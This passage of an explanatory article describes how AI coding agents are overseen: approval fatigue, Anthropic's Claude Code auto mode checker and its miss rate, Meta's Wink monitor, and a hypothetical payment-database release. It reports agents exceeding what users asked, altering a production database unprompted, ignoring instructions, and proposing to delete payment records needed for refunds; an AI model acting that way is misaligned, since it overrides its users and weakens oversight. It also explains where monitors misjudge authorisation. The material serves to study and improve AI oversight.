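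Palcuie considers the last recipe the simplest win. The engineer on call thinks aloud in a shared channel, and at the end of the shift Claude condenses the 200 to 400 messages into a paragraph with links for the next person. He offers no measurements for any of the five recipes. The recipes fit his account of what Claude does well, but another team would need to try them on its own systems.

### Automatic approval

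People stop paying attention when an agent asks permission too often, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests. Most requests were harmless, so this does not mean users missed 93% of the dangerous ones, but the habit of accepting makes a dangerous request easier to overlook. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, June 2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer similarly concluded that human approval breaks down under repetition.

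Auto mode hands most of these approvals to another AI model. The agent can read files and edit code inside the project without a check, because the user can review and undo those edits. The second model checks other actions, such as commands that could delete something or contact an outside service. A fast first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reasons about the flagged actions. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to allow a bad action. When the checker blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and a person takes over.

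In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked about 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 real cases. At these rates, if an agent took 10,000 actions and 50 were dangerous, auto mode would block about 40 harmless actions and let eight or nine dangerous ones through.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised. For example, it might treat a user's request to "clean up" a set of changes as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all approvals, but arguably a step backwards for people who read every request. It does not recommend the mode as a replacement for careful human review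 of high-stakes infrastructure. Its incident log includes an agent that tried to change the structure of a production database without being asked.

Auto mode also leaves it to the engineer to redirect the agent. The shop's agent edited a file inside the project to fix the wrong cause, and auto mode would have allowed that edit without sending it to the checker.

### Automatic redirection

Meta has tried to automate part of the work of redirecting agents. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to classify about 43,000 sessions in which Meta's engineers used coding agents, and the model found misbehaviour in 29% of them. The most common kinds were ignoring instructions and repeatedly misusing tools. Agents also made changes nobody had requested or got stuck in a loop.

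Wink is a second AI model that reads the agent's record every few steps while the agent keeps working. If it detects one of these problems, it adds a note, hidden from the engineer, to the agent's conversation. In one session, an engineer asked for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent began reading the code by itself. Wink reminded it of the instruction, and the agent ran the tool.

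The agent recovered in about 91% of the sessions where Wink intervened once, and in 79% of those where it intervened several times. Another AI model judged recovery by reading the next 15 steps. It counted an agent as recovered if the particular misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was making progress, so a recovered session could still end in bad code. Some agents would have recovered without Wink, as the researchers saw when a note arrived late.

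The effect looks smaller in comparisons with sessions that had no notes. When Meta ran Wink's detector on two random groups of sessions and let it send notes in only one, the rate of misbehaviour was about a fifth lower in that group. In a 15-day trial on live work, engineers stepped in 4.2% fewer times per session. The effect is real but small, partly because a note about a misread instruction can lead the agent to stop and ask the engineer, which adds an interruption. Engineers also step in for reasons that Wink doesn't look for, such as a plausible but wrong diagnosis by an agent that is following its instructions, using its tools properly and making steady progress.

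When a note failed, it was usually because the agent ignored it. Nanda and colleagues tested Wink only at Meta. They expect better models to reduce some misbehaviour but not all of it. Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than Sonnet 4.5 but got stuck in loops more often.

### Releasing a risky database change

A hypothetical release at the online shop shows how these practices fit together. The shop has fixed the repeat payment requests and now wants its database to block a second charge for the same order in case a future bug sends one. Each of the database's four million payment records has a separate reference for every payment attempt. The shop plans to add a column for an identifier that all attempts for an order share, allow only one successful charge per identifier, and finally delete the old references.

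The engineer sorts the steps by how hard they are to undo. Adding a column is harmless, since existing software ignores it. The new rule could block real payments, but the team can switch it off in seconds. Deleting the old references is permanent, so a person will do that. The agent will do most of the rest, working on a copy of the database with names and card details removed and using an account that cannot access the live database.

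The engineer asks the agent to stop once it has a plan. The agent reports that the rule cannot take effect yet, because 312 orders already have two successful charges for the same amount, and it proposes deleting the later record of each pair. The engineer recognises these as old double charges and knows the shop needs the records to refund customers. The engineer tells the agent to keep every record, apply the rule only to new payments, and mark any pair it can't explain. In 290 pairs the charges are about five seconds apart, which is consistent with the server repeating requests. The agent marks the other 22, and a colleague in customer service reviews them.

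Meanwhile, a colleague who has not seen the agent's code writes tests from the requirement. One test simulates a slow reply and passes. In another, a customer pays for an order partly with a gift card and partly with a credit card, and the new rule blocks the second payment. Neither the agent nor the engineer had considered split payments. The agent changes the rule to allow one charge for each part of an order, and both tests pass.

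Before the release, the engineer restores last night's backup on a spare machine to check that it works. The new software then handles 1% of orders for a day, which is enough to reveal a fault that breaks most payments, and 10% over the following week. The team has agreed beforehand to roll back if any order is charged twice, or if more than 35 payments in 1,000 fail when 20 is normal. During this period the software writes both the old references and the new identifier. If the team rolls back, the old version will have the data it needs, and the rule will ignore records without the new identifier.

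Nothing goes wrong, and the new version reaches every customer. The old references stay for another month, until the payment company has responded slowly on at least one afternoon and the records show no double charges from it. The agent then prepares the command to delete them and lists what it will remove. A second engineer who knows the payment system reads the list, which contains one column and no rows. The first engineer then takes a fresh backup and runs the command. They keep that backup for 90 days. Restoring all of it would erase every payment made since, so if a forgotten report needs the old references, they will copy back only that column.
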